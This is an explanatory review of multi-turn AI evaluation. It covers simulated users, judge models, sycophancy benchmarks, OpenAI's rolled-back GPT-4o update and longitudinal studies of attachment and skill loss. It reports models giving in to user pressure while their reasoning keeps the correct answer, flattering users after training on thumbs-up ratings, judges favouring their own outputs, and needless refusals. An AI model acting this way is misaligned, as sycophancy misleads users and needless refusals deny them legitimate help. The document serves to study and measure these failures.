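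Researchers have begun to publish studies with real patients, but so far on narrower questions. *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (Live Well News, 2026) describes a study in one hospital's clinic. Doctors watched every chat and never had to stop one on the safety grounds set in advance, though they corrected or added to as many as six. The chatbot's job was to collect the patient's information, the step where many conversations in Bean and colleagues' study failed. But the clinic study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether patients were better off.

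Another study, by Cotte and colleagues, looked at what patients did after using an AI tool built to assess symptoms. According to Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment led to more appropriate patient care-seeking decisions*, the tool reduced patients' uncertainty and led to more appropriate use of healthcare. A tool built for this one purpose may do better than a general chatbot that relies on patients to volunteer details.

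Testing single replies can also make an assistant look worse than it is in use. When a 2026 study criticised ChatGPT Health's medical advice, OpenAI objected that the product is meant for conversations with follow-up questions, which a single response to a medical scenario doesn't reflect (Advisory Board, 2026). The objection is reasonable if the scenario leaves out information. But the conversations in Bean and colleagues' study allowed any number of follow-ups and still had worse results than one prompt containing the whole case.

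### Satisfied users and successful users

Nearly all Americans who use chatbots for health information find it helpful, according to a Pew Research Center survey that Yam (2026) describes in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*. This is hard to reconcile with the medical study's results if "helpful" means that people end up better informed. In that study, people who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes, even though they had named relevant conditions less often and chosen the right course of action no more often.

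Froma and colleagues measured the accuracy of participants' answers and their ratings of the assistant for three versions, built on Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. Participants who used the middle model were clearly more accurate than those who used the smallest, and about as accurate as those who used the largest. But on a combined scale of usability and satisfaction, the average ratings were 7.0 for the smallest model, 4.4 for the middle one and 7.7 for the largest. Only the difference between the middle and the largest was statistically significant. A developer who relied on the ratings would have had no reason to replace the smallest model with the middle one, although that change improved people's answers.

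Participants in this experiment never learned which of their answers were right. They could rate how easy the assistant was to use and how reliable it seemed, but not their own success. A judge model without a reference answer has much the same limitation.

People's own problems rarely have a right answer. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 UK residents talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a personal problem with health, work or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. A judge model screened every message for harmful advice, and people checked the messages it flagged. After this check, only 0.09% of all messages looked potentially harmful.

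Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had discussed a problem reported following the advice. Their well-being was no higher than that of the control group, and the two groups gave similar answers when asked whether the advice had made them feel better. So even when advice passes a safety check and most people follow it, it may not leave them measurably better off than a chat about hobbies would.

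The advice may still have been useful. Everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot, and 59.5% of the control group also reported following some of its advice, so the trial compared two kinds of conversation. A single session may also be too little to change someone's general well-being, even if it helped with the problem they discussed.

Participants in Luettgau and colleagues' study had weeks to see what came of the advice before they judged it, as did the shoppers in Liang and colleagues' experiment before they rated the chatbot a second time. A judge model given only the reply can estimate how much a user will like it at first. Given a reference answer, it can also check whether the reply is correct, but its score is then closer to a measure of AI-alone accuracy, which predicted people's success on individual questions poorly in *ChatBench*.

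GPT-4o advised the participant with the headache to lie down in a dark room. A judge that saw only the participant's message and this reply might accept the advice as sensible for a migraine, though a careful judge might mark it down for not asking how the headache began. A judge that also had the full case could recognise that the reply had missed an emergency. Developers can supply the full case whenever they write it themselves, and doing so would reveal many failures of the first kind. The judge still couldn't tell whether someone who received the right advice would go to hospital, so developers would have to ask people what they decided.

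## Can simulated users and automatic judges replace people in conversation tests?

Tests with real people are slow and expensive. Bean and colleagues' medical study needed 1,298 participants to test three chatbots, and newer models had replaced all three by the time the results appeared. Developers who want to test every new version of an assistant therefore often use language models to write the user's messages and rate the finished conversation.

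The simulated user and the automatic judge can each fail separately. For example, a simulated tenant who mentions Scotland in the first message makes the assistant's task easier than a real tenant would. Even a perfect judge would then be scoring a conversation that few real tenants would have had.

### People in place of the simulated customer

τ-bench tests customer-service agents on 165 tasks for an airline and an online shop, such as changing a booking or returning an order. A language model normally plays the customer, who gets a written goal. The agent has to follow company rules, and a program checks at the end whether the company's database is in the right state. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 US adults play the customer instead. Three separate groups of people worked through all the tasks with GPT-5.2 as the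 agent. The researchers then compared 31 simulated users with the human customers.

The comparison produces an index, which is the plain average of six scores out of 100. Four of the scores describe behaviour: writing style, how much information the customer gives at once, how the customer handles uncertainty and asks questions, and how the customer reacts to problems. Each combines several measures, such as the share of messages that contain a polite word. If a measure is M for the simulator and H for people, then:

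similarity = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

People were polite in 15.3% of messages and GPT-4o in 49.0%, so the similarity is 100 × 30.6 / 64.3, or about 48. The fifth score compares the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people at five levels of task difficulty. The sixth compares the ratings the model and people give the same conversations.

The best simulator was DeepSeek-V3.1. The last column shows how closely the groups of people resembled one another.

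| Part of the index | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Between groups of people |
|---|---|---|
| Writing style | 45.1 | 87.4 |
| Amount of information | 86.6 | 97.9 |
| Uncertainty and questions | 74.5 | 88.0 |
| Reaction to problems | 87.6 | 93.5 |
| Agent's success rate | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| Ratings of the conversation | 74.3 | 97.4 |
| Average | 76.0 | 92.7 |

Writing style and ratings account for about two-thirds of the gap. A developer who only wants to know how often an agent succeeds might therefore care more about the fifth score than the average. Stronger models weren't reliably better at playing customers. GPT-4o-mini scored 72.1, almost the same as GPT-5 and well above Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 66.0.

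### What simulated users do differently

In Zhou and colleagues' study, 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of those GPT-4o wrote as a simulated customer. In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, one participant typed only those, got an error, tried again with a user ID, and later couldn't say which order included the purifier. That conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o answered in full sentences, confirmed the order and the refund method together, and finished in three turns.

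Simulated customers also tolerate more mistakes from the agent. In another task, the agent opened the wrong flight reservation, and the human participant's replies shrank to "No" and "Wrong reservation". GPT-4o, as the customer, apologised for not knowing the right number and told the agent to add three bags to the open reservation, even though the agent had just described it as a different trip. But GPT-4o also expressed uncertainty in 14.6% of its messages, twice as often as people did, sometimes with theatrical remarks about being cursed with bad luck.

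Ordinary chats show similar differences. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 real conversations on 16 subjects, from travel to mental health, and had seven simulated users attempt the same tasks with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant. Their framework, realsim, compares real and simulated users on eight features, including their goals, feedback, emotions, knowledge and spelling mistakes. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation. GPT-4o-mini wrote 418 when told to act as a human user, and GPT-5.2 wrote 659.

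The models told to act as users also praised the assistant more than real people did and revealed more about their supposed relationships and plans. Sometimes their requests differed too. Real people applying for jobs mostly asked the chatbot to write or edit something, while GPT-4o-mini often asked how to improve a résumé. A test with this simulated user would measure how well an assistant gives advice, although most applicants want help with writing or editing.

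In *AUTOSIM*, Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer (2026) found the same wordiness in conversations with search systems. Before tuning, their simulated user wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users. The gap was larger in the customer-service chats of *Screen Before You Serve*.

### How an easy user raises the scores

The agent in Zhou and colleagues' study completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models that played customers than with people. An agent doesn't have to ask for details when the customer supplies them all, and it has more chances to recover from a mistake when the customer stays patient.

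The study doesn't show how much each of these habits contributed. The people in it were also playing roles, and someone who copies an invented user ID from an instruction sheet may make mistakes that a real customer wouldn't. This could have lowered the success rate with people somewhat.

The search experiment shows more directly how a simulated user can hide failures. Zerhoudi and colleagues took 116 points in conversations where real users' messages retrieved very little, and searched again with simulated users' messages. They scored the results from 0 to 1 by how many relevant passages appeared near the top. Real users' messages scored 0.016, and the wordy simulator's scored about 0.15. The real messages retrieved nothing relevant in 86% of cases, and in 57% of those the simulator's messages retrieved something relevant. A developer who tested only with this simulator and required a score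 of at least 0.05 would have released a system that failed on most of the real messages.

Shorter messages didn't solve the problem. A simulator told to be brief used only 9 words per search but still scored 0.087 too high. Its messages didn't leave out the same things that real users' messages do.

An inflated score matters less if a developer only wants to rank systems. In the same study, a model's ratings of the retrieved passages ranked 12 search systems in much the same order as official human assessments. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.66 on data from 2023, which means that about 83% of pairs of systems were in the right order, and 0.91 on data from 2024 and 2025. But the systems varied widely in quality. Among the six closest in quality, τ was 0.33 in 2023, which could be chance, and 0.87 in 2024. Zhou and colleagues tested only one agent with people, so their study can't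 show whether simulated customers would rank two similar agents correctly.

### Can better prompts make simulated users realistic?

Describing real users' habits in the prompt can make a simulated user more realistic in some ways but less so in others. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people, but the model now expressed uncertainty twice as often as people did and showed even less emotion than before. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

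Detailed characters can also make simulated users less realistic. When Liu and colleagues gave each simulated user a suitable background, such as a recent diabetes diagnosis, all three models became less like real users in what they revealed about themselves. GPT-5.2 went from 659 to 2,102 words per conversation.

Training on real users' messages has worked better. Zerhoudi and colleagues trained a program to distinguish real messages from simulated ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.88 against the original simulator and about 0.84 against the best prompt they found. When they fine-tuned a small open model on real messages, the program's score fell to 0.45. Three people who read whole dialogues spotted the original simulator in at least 28 of 30 trials, but the fine-tuned one in no more than 11. The search system scored only 0.014 higher with the fine-tuned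 simulator than with real users, a difference that could be due to chance. The "real" messages came from the organisers of a search competition, so they may differ from what the public types.

Fine-tuned simulators may not work well outside the kind of conversation they were trained on. UserLM, a model trained on the user's side of WildChat conversations, was generally the closest to real users in realsim. About 7% of its feedback labels would have to change to match real users' feedback, compared with 45% for GPT-4o-mini. But it had an advantage because some of the test conversations came from the same collection as its training data. Its recommended settings also reject any message longer than 25 words.

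In the customer-service study, UserLM's index was only 62.0. UserLM gave nearly twice as many order numbers and similar details per message as people did, and it sometimes opened the conversation as if it were the agent. WildChat users bring their own problems, so UserLM may not have learned to play a customer from a page of instructions.

### Assistants trained against simulated users

A simulator doesn't need to be realistic in every way if it helps developers build better assistants. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* by training copies of the same small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, with different simulated users. One simulator was a larger Qwen model told to role-play a user, and another was that same model fine-tuned on WildChat users' messages. Judge models rewarded the assistant for each whole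 conversation, and only the simulator varied.

The researchers then had 283 people write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with two of the assistants. For at least five turns, participants saw two replies side by side, chose one, and continued from it.

| Comparison | Share of choices won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with role-player, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5% to 54.9% |
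| Trained with fine-tuned simulator, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3% to 61.8% |
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator, against trained with role-player | 57.3% | 53.4% to 61.1% |

People thus showed no clear preference for the assistant trained with the role-player over the untrained one. But in conversations with that role-player, training raised the assistant's score from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. A developer who tested the assistant only with the role-player used in training would have reported a large improvement that people didn't notice.

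Testing the assistant trained with the role-player on a different simulator would have given some warning. When the role-player acted as the user, this assistant scored almost the same as the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator. When the fine-tuned simulator acted as the user, it scored 72.9, compared with 82.5 for the other assistant.

Better role-playing helped to some extent. On WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real WildChat conversations, the assistant trained with the basic role-player beat the untrained one 55.4% of the time. Starting from real opening messages and adding personalities raised the win rate to 61.3%, and the fine-tuned simulator raised it to 68.4%. A larger role-playing model brought no clear gain, but a larger fine-tuned simulator raised the win rate to 75.0%.

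The gains may not extend to every kind of task. Participants tested the assistants only on writing, and on WildBench the choice of simulator made no clear difference for maths or coding. Both assistants continued from whichever reply the participant preferred, so neither had to continue from all of its own early mistakes. Role-players can sometimes be useful in training, too. *CollabLLM* used one, and its trained model saved people time.

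### Readers' ratings and users' ratings

Models can also rate conversations, and they agree with human readers about as well on whole conversations as on single replies. In *Learning an Efficient Multi-Turn Dialogue Evaluator from Multiple Judges*, Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had five researchers compare everyday conversations between students and chatbots. GPT-4o, Grok-3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 agreed with the researchers' majority verdict in 65% to 68% of cases, or 78% to 81% excluding ties. But the researchers, like the judge models, were reading other people's conversations, so these figures don't measure agreement with the students who took part.

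An automatic judge may rate a conversation differently from the people who took part in it. Zhou and colleagues asked their participants to rate the agent after each task and had GPT-5.1 rate the same conversations. The model's overall score was higher by 18% of the scale, or about 0.7 points on a scale from 1 to 5. It rated the agent as much more human-like than people did and gave higher scores for willingness to use it again, but was slightly less likely to rate the task as complete. Part of the difference may arise because a model reading a transcript doesn't have to wait for replies or type the same number twice. The interface may also have contributed, since the chat window showed participants the agent's intermediate steps, which some found verbose.

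A fixed rule avoids a judge model's biases, but it may measure something other than success as users see it. In the same study, users called the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench's program marked as failed, and in at most 67% of those it marked as passed. Their ratings of efficiency, smoothness and overall quality were nearly the same for both sets of conversations.

The program may have been right in some of those cases. A customer can't see the database and may leave happy after the agent has refunded the wrong amount. The program also passes an agent that correctly refuses a forbidden request, though the customer gets nothing. But earlier audits found errors in the benchmark's tasks and checks. A company would want to know both whether the agent did the right thing and whether the customer was satisfied, and neither result can substitute for the other.

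### One flaw in one turn

To find out which problems judge models overlook, researchers can plant them. In Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), *RankJudge*, GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of conversations about the same research paper or company report. In one conversation of each pair, a single reply had one of seven flaws:

- it contradicted an earlier reply;
- it avoided the question;
- it buried the answer in a muddled explanation;
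- it invented an answer that the document didn't contain;
- it ignored an instruction from earlier in the conversation;
- it answered an ambiguous question without asking what the user meant;
- it refused a question that the document could answer.

In the other conversation, the assistant faced a similar situation but responded well. A judge got credit only if it identified the better conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw.

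The researchers rated 21 judges and 652 pairs on one scale, using the same Bradley–Terry model as Chatbot Arena. A judge whose rating equals a pair's difficulty has an even chance of judging it correctly, and a judge rated 400 points above the pair has 10-to-1 odds of doing so.

Missing clarification was the hardest flaw to catch, with a median difficulty of 1525, followed by muddled explanations at 1475. Needless refusals and invented answers were the easiest, at 849. The table shows what the ratings imply for four of the judges.

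| Judge | Rating | Typical missing clarification | Typical needless refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1959 | 92% | over 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1706 | 74% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1510 | 48% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 762 | 1% | 38% |

A developer using Claude Opus 4.7 as the judge would catch almost every needless refusal but miss about half of the cases where the assistant should have asked a question instead of guessing. Such guesses contributed to many of the failures in Laban and colleagues' split tasks, and to the advice that someone with a brain haemorrhage should lie down in a dark room.

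The low scores are partly due to strict marking. A judge that detects the problem but labels it evasion gets no credit, and the weaker judges chose evasion far too often. Some of the missing clarifications were also debatable. When the researchers checked 120 pairs by hand, they removed 17 as ambiguous or mislabelled, and 11 of those were missing clarifications.

The results also depended on which model wrote the conversations. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote them instead of GPT-5.5, Opus rose from 11th place to 3rd and GPT-5.5 fell from 2nd to 7th, while the order of the other judges hardly changed. Self-preference can therefore affect tests of judge models too.

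### Why averaging over turns fails

A developer might try to score a conversation by averaging the scores of its replies. Suppose the tenant first explains that the landlord still has to write a reference, so no message should threaten legal action. The assistant drafts a friendly email, explains how deposits work in Scotland, and then suggests waiting a week. A judge scores each of these replies 9 out of 10. A week later, the tenant asks for a reminder to send to the landlord, and the assistant writes a clear, well-organised letter that ends with a threat to go to court.

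A judge that sees only the last request and the letter might give the letter another 9, for an average of 9. Each reply looks good by itself, but the letter breaks the tenant's first condition and could make them lose the reference.

Showing the judge the whole conversation only partly solves this. If it detects the threat and gives the letter a 2, the assistant still averages (9 + 9 + 9 + 2) / 4 = 7.25. Another assistant that gets 7 for each of four plain but usable replies ranks lower, although the tenant could safely send the reminder it wrote. In a longer conversation, the mistake lowers the average even less, since nine 9s and one 2 average 8.3.

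Other simple rules also have problems. Using the lowest score would catch the threat, but it would also penalize an assistant that makes an early mistake and corrects it. Scoring only the last reply would ignore help given earlier. For a task like the tenant's, the developer could list the user's conditions, check whether the finished letter meets all of them, and count the turns separately.

*DistressBench* shows how much scores can depend on which turns count. Its judges give credit only for what the assistant does in its final reply. When the researchers gave credit for anything the assistant had done at any turn, models met another 13.5% of the criteria, and agreement with the clinicians' labels, corrected for chance, fell from 0.81 to 0.61. The clinicians had also been told to grade only the final turn, so the drop in agreement doesn't show that the final-turn rule is better. Which rule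 is better may depend on whether someone in a crisis remembers a helpline number from two messages ago or needs to see it again.

### When people don't agree on what to measure

Judge models can do well when people share a clear standard. In *DistressBench*, the majority verdict of three judge models agreed with individual clinicians at 0.73 on the final reply, while the clinicians agreed with one another at 0.64. The turn-by-turn labels that the researchers withdrew could not be used to assess a judge, because the clinicians' agreement was only about 0.03 on how safe each reply was and about 0.05 on whether it was fit to send.

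The clinicians may have agreed about most replies despite the low figures, because agreement corrected for chance can be low when nearly everything gets the same label. For example, they gave the same verdict 92.8% of the time on whether a final reply mentioned that the chatbot wasn't a clinician, but their corrected agreement was just 0.27 because such mentions were rare.

The questions also differed. Clinicians checked the final reply against specific criteria, such as whether it named a crisis line, but gave a general verdict on each turn. More specific questions might have improved agreement on individual turns. Without them, a developer could train a judge to score every turn but would have no reliable way to check its scores.

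### Testing a smaller sample with people

Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain. Developers can then check whether the ranking of their agents stays the same.

Testers could also use the results with people to correct the simulated success rate, as prediction-powered inference does for judge models' scores. Suppose an agent succeeds on 78% of 125 tasks with a simulated customer. On another 40 tasks, it succeeds 31 times with the simulator and 25 times with people, so its success rate is 15 percentage points lower with people. The corrected success rate is 78 − 15 = 63%.

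As with judge models, the correction can add more noise than it removes. If the agent's result differed between the person and the simulator on 12 of the 40 tasks, the corrected estimate would have a margin of error of about 18 points. The 40 human results alone would give 62.5%, with a margin of about 15 points. A simulator improves the estimate only if the agent tends to succeed and fail on the same tasks with the simulator as it does with people.

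Simulated users are more useful for finding an agent's faults than for showing that it works. If an agent can't help a simulated customer who is patient and provides every detail, it will probably struggle with real customers too. The developer can also rerun the same task after each attempted fix. Success with such a simulated customer is much weaker evidence that the agent will help real ones.

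## What effects on users build up over many turns?

Suppose the tenant believes the landlord is keeping the deposit out of spite, and complains about it to an assistant every evening for a month. Thirty sympathetic replies could leave the tenant certain of the landlord's motives, less willing to listen to a friend who doubts them, and, if the assistant also writes the tenant's letters, out of practice at writing them. A judge model that scored each reply separately might approve all thirty, because each one does no harm on its own.

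To detect these effects, researchers have to follow a conversation or a person over time and compare the result with what would have happened otherwise. The table gives a test for each effect.

| Effect | What to measure | Period | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yielding to pressure | First turn on which the assistant gives up a correct answer | 5 to 25 turns | The same questions from a user who doesn't object |
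| Growing belief in something false | The user's confidence in the claim | Before, after and weeks later | Users randomly given a neutral assistant |
| Emotional dependence | Distress when access ends, and time spent with other people | Weeks to months | Users of a less personal assistant, and people without one |
| Misplaced trust | How often the user follows wrong advice as well as right advice | Several sessions | Similar users who decide without the advice |
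| Lost practice | Score on a test taken without AI | Days to months later | People who practised without AI |

### How long does a correct answer last?

Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, often appears only when a user objects. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) introduced a test with 500 five-turn conversations. The test measures the average turn on which a model first departs from the expected position and the number of times it reverses its position. The user's objections follow strategies chosen in advance, while in newer tests a simulated user reacts to the assistant's latest reply.

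In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user argue for a mistaken belief for up to 25 turns. They used 100 questions that rest on a factual error and 100 that rest on a stereotype. In one conversation, the user was sure that traffic lights detect cars by weight. DeepSeek V4 Pro explained that the sensors detect metal, was still firm on turn 9, and gave in on turn 12. A conversation counted as a collapse only if the model asserted the false belief as generally true. The table shows the share of questions on which each model had collapsed by a given turn.

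| Model | False fact, turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 25 | Stereotype, turn 5 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 93% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 76% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 62% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 45% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

For each model, the figures for false facts include between two and eight questions that the model got wrong from the start. Claude Sonnet 5 was also the judge, which may have affected its own result. A person checked 100 verdicts and agreed with 88.

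A five-turn test would have missed most of GPT-5.6 Terra's collapses. But the collapse rate can only rise during a conversation, because each collapse stays in the count. Whether the pressure builds up depends on how often a model gives in on the questions where it hasn't yet done so. GPT-5.6 Terra gave in on 20 of the remaining 75 false facts (27%) in turns 6 to 10, and on 7 of the remaining 42 (17%) in turns 21 to 25. Its risk did not grow, perhaps because it had already given in on the questions it was least sure of. Gemini 3.1 Pro does seem to have weakened, giving in on 45 of 94 questions (48%) in turns 2 to 5 and on 42 of the remaining 49 (86%) in turns 6 to 10.

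When Tang and colleagues replaced the adaptive simulated user with fixed scripts, DeepSeek V4 Pro collapsed on 20% of the false facts within five turns, compared with 50% in the full test. Emotional appeals seemed to work best. Models weakened their position on 44% of the turns after one, compared with 20% after a faulty logical argument. But the simulated user chose its own tactics, so it may have turned to emotional appeals when a model was already weakening its position.

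When the models gave in, they usually still had the right answer. In 83% of the cases where DeepSeek V4 Pro's reply conceded a false factual claim, its written reasoning still contained the correct position.

Few real users argue for 25 turns. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, tested eight models in more ordinary conversations of five user messages and five replies. In one, an employee anxious about a performance review presses the assistant to justify manipulating test data. Across 390 such scenarios, the rate of sycophancy ranged from 26% (Grok 4.6) to 64% (Gemini 3.8 Flash). About two-thirds of these failures were minor, such as a flattering sentence whose removal wouldn't change the advice. The rates don't estimate how often sycophancy occurs in ordinary use, because the researchers wrote two versions of each scenario and favoured the one on which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash,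 one of the eight models, failed.

About 94% of the failures that the judge model cited came after the first reply, compared with the 80% expected if failures were equally likely in all five replies. Part of the difference arises because the most common failure, abandoning a position under pressure, can't happen until the assistant has taken a position in an earlier reply. Still, a test that stopped after one reply would have missed nearly all of these failures.

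Reducing sycophancy can make an assistant less supportive. Pulipaka and colleagues told the models to put accuracy first, which cut Gemini 3.8 Flash's sycophancy rate from 64% to 7%. But its failure rate rose from 5.5% to 42% in 110 other scenarios that tested whether it responded properly to users' feelings and choices. With a prompt that asked for both accuracy and warmth, the sycophancy rate was 25% and the failure rate was about 1%. The researchers had tuned that prompt on their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere. A developer who measured only sycophancy would have chosen the accuracy-first prompt and missed the rise in failures in the other scenarios.

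### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and began withdrawing it four days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One was an extra training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings probably added to the problem because they sometimes favour agreeable replies.

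Most of the tests before release did not reveal a problem. The new version generally did well on OpenAI's sets of test prompts covering maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. In an A/B test, the small share of users who got the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but their concerns were mostly about tone and style. Nobody flagged sycophancy, and no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI chose to go with the users' approval over the testers' impressions and released the new version.

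After two days of monitoring, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday 27 April. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then committed to adding sycophancy tests to its release process, giving more weight to hands-on testing, and blocking launches over problems such as deception or unreliability even if A/B results were good. It also planned an optional trial phase for users who wanted to give feedback before a launch. In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the failure on too much focus on short-term feedback and said it planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

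The episode shows that users can approve of a new version that is worse by the developer's own standards, so short-term approval is not enough to justify a release. Neither account includes data on what happened to people who took the model's advice, so the episode doesn't show how far approval diverged from usefulness. Long conversations may not have been necessary to expose the fault. A single-turn test designed to detect flattery might have caught it, but OpenAI was assessing general quality and approval.

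### What changes over weeks of use

Users can come to like an assistant less while growing more attached to it. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 UK adults talk to a version of Llama-3.1-70B every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal states to make five versions, from a cold, formal one to one that joked, talked about itself and acted like a friend.

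In the first conversation, participants rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. Developers often train models on preferences from a single conversation, which here would have overstated how much people enjoyed the friendlier versions over time.

Helpfulness ratings did not reflect users' growing attachment. Averaged over the month, they differed by only 0.2 points between the friendlier and colder versions. Yet users of the friendlier versions were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended and about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship. Among all participants, 23% came to want the model more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people given a friendlier version instead of a colder one, one more would show this pattern.

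The friendlier versions had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. Luettgau and colleagues also found no gain in well-being from discussing personal problems with GPT-4o.

Some beliefs also changed only with repeated use. After four weeks, users of the friendlier versions gave answers about 5 points more favourable to the idea that AI is conscious. In a separate trial where people had just one conversation, there was no clear difference a month later, so a single-session study would have missed this effect.

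Evidence that sycophancy entrenches people's views over time is weaker. In the main trial of *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 1,364 US adults either used no AI or had 12 conversations with one over three weeks. The AI users discussed personal matters, such as a plan to end a friendship, with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o. People who used the sycophantic version were no more certain of their views than those who used the neutral one, and no less intellectually humble. Earlier studies had found that people held more extreme political views, and were less willing to consider their own part in a conflict, after a single conversation with a sycophantic AI.

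People rated conversations with the sycophantic version as more helpful and were more inclined to act on its advice, which was more self-centred than the other versions' advice. By the end, they were nearly as likely to turn to the assistant for advice as to close friends and family. This is close to evidence of misplaced trust, but the study didn't establish which advice was bad. To measure misplaced trust directly, researchers would have to include some advice they know to be wrong and see whether people still follow it.

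In the same trial, participants with the sycophantic version spent just as much time with other people as those with the neutral version, but were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social contact (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70). A judge model that predicted how helpful users would find each conversation would still have favoured the sycophantic version.

Some other studies suggest larger effects, but their evidence is weaker. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Those who used it longest were lonelier at the end, socialised less and depended on it more, even after the researchers adjusted for how participants had started. But participants chose how long to talk, and people who became lonelier during the month for other reasons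 may have talked more as a result. Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but the study had no group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain the fall.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters, for about a year. Continued AI companionship was associated with lower well-being, but only 439 of the 1,182 original participants answered the second survey, and participants chose how much to use the service.

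In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people who talked to a companion chatbot for 21 days did not differ in loneliness, social health or relationships from people who played word games. The chatbot users wanted social contact more than the word-game players did after one and two weeks, but this difference had disappeared by day 21. Chatbots built for mental health may do better. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) cites an earlier laboratory study in which structured chatbot conversations raised well-being, though only in the short term.

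### Better work now, less skill later

An assistant can improve a piece of work while the user learns less from doing it. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 secondary-school pupils. Pupils who had unrestricted access to GPT-4 did 48% better on practice problems than pupils without it, but 17% worse on a later exam they took alone. Unrestricted access would have scored higher than no access on a test of how well the assistant helped with the practice, even though it led to worse exam results.

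AI help can reduce people's persistence and unaided performance within one session. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people solved fraction problems. Some had an AI assistant for the first 12 problems, then lost it without warning. On the last three, they did worse and persisted less than people who had worked alone throughout. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that unaided performance dropped by about 0.42 standard deviations across all the trials in this project, which had 1,222 participants. The drop was concentrated among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

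The same review describes both losses and gains in learning over longer periods. In a trial by Barcaui with 120 people, those who had studied with a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. But in a trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained after a week. People who had asked the assistant to explain concepts gained most, while those who had it write text lost their gains once they had to work alone.

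Participants chose how to use the assistant, and keener learners may ask for more explanations, so the result doesn't establish that explanations are good for learning and finished answers are bad. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) has the same limitation. In that experiment with logic puzzles, people who had asked for AI help did worse after losing it. How much reasoning they had still done for themselves mattered more than how often they had asked. Researchers could test whether the kind of help makes the difference by randomly giving some people an assistant that offers only hints.

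When people learn less, they don't necessarily lose a skill they already had. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) argues that current experiments don't establish lasting skill loss. The closest evidence is a 2025 clinical study by Budzyń and colleagues, which found a decline in performance after exposure to AI. Because it only compared performance before and after, other changes over the same period could explain the decline. A stronger study would randomly give half of a group of experienced workers an AI tool for several months, then test everyone without it.

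### Testing effects on people

These studies support a broader argument for interactive evaluation, which measures what repeated exchanges do to people. Most safety tests score one reply at a time, so they can't detect harm that builds up from many acceptable replies. They also assume a typical user and examine text, although a manipulative sentence does harm only if it changes what someone believes or does. An interactive evaluation starts from what the user is trying to do, specifies which model behaviour might cause which change in the user, and measures that change.

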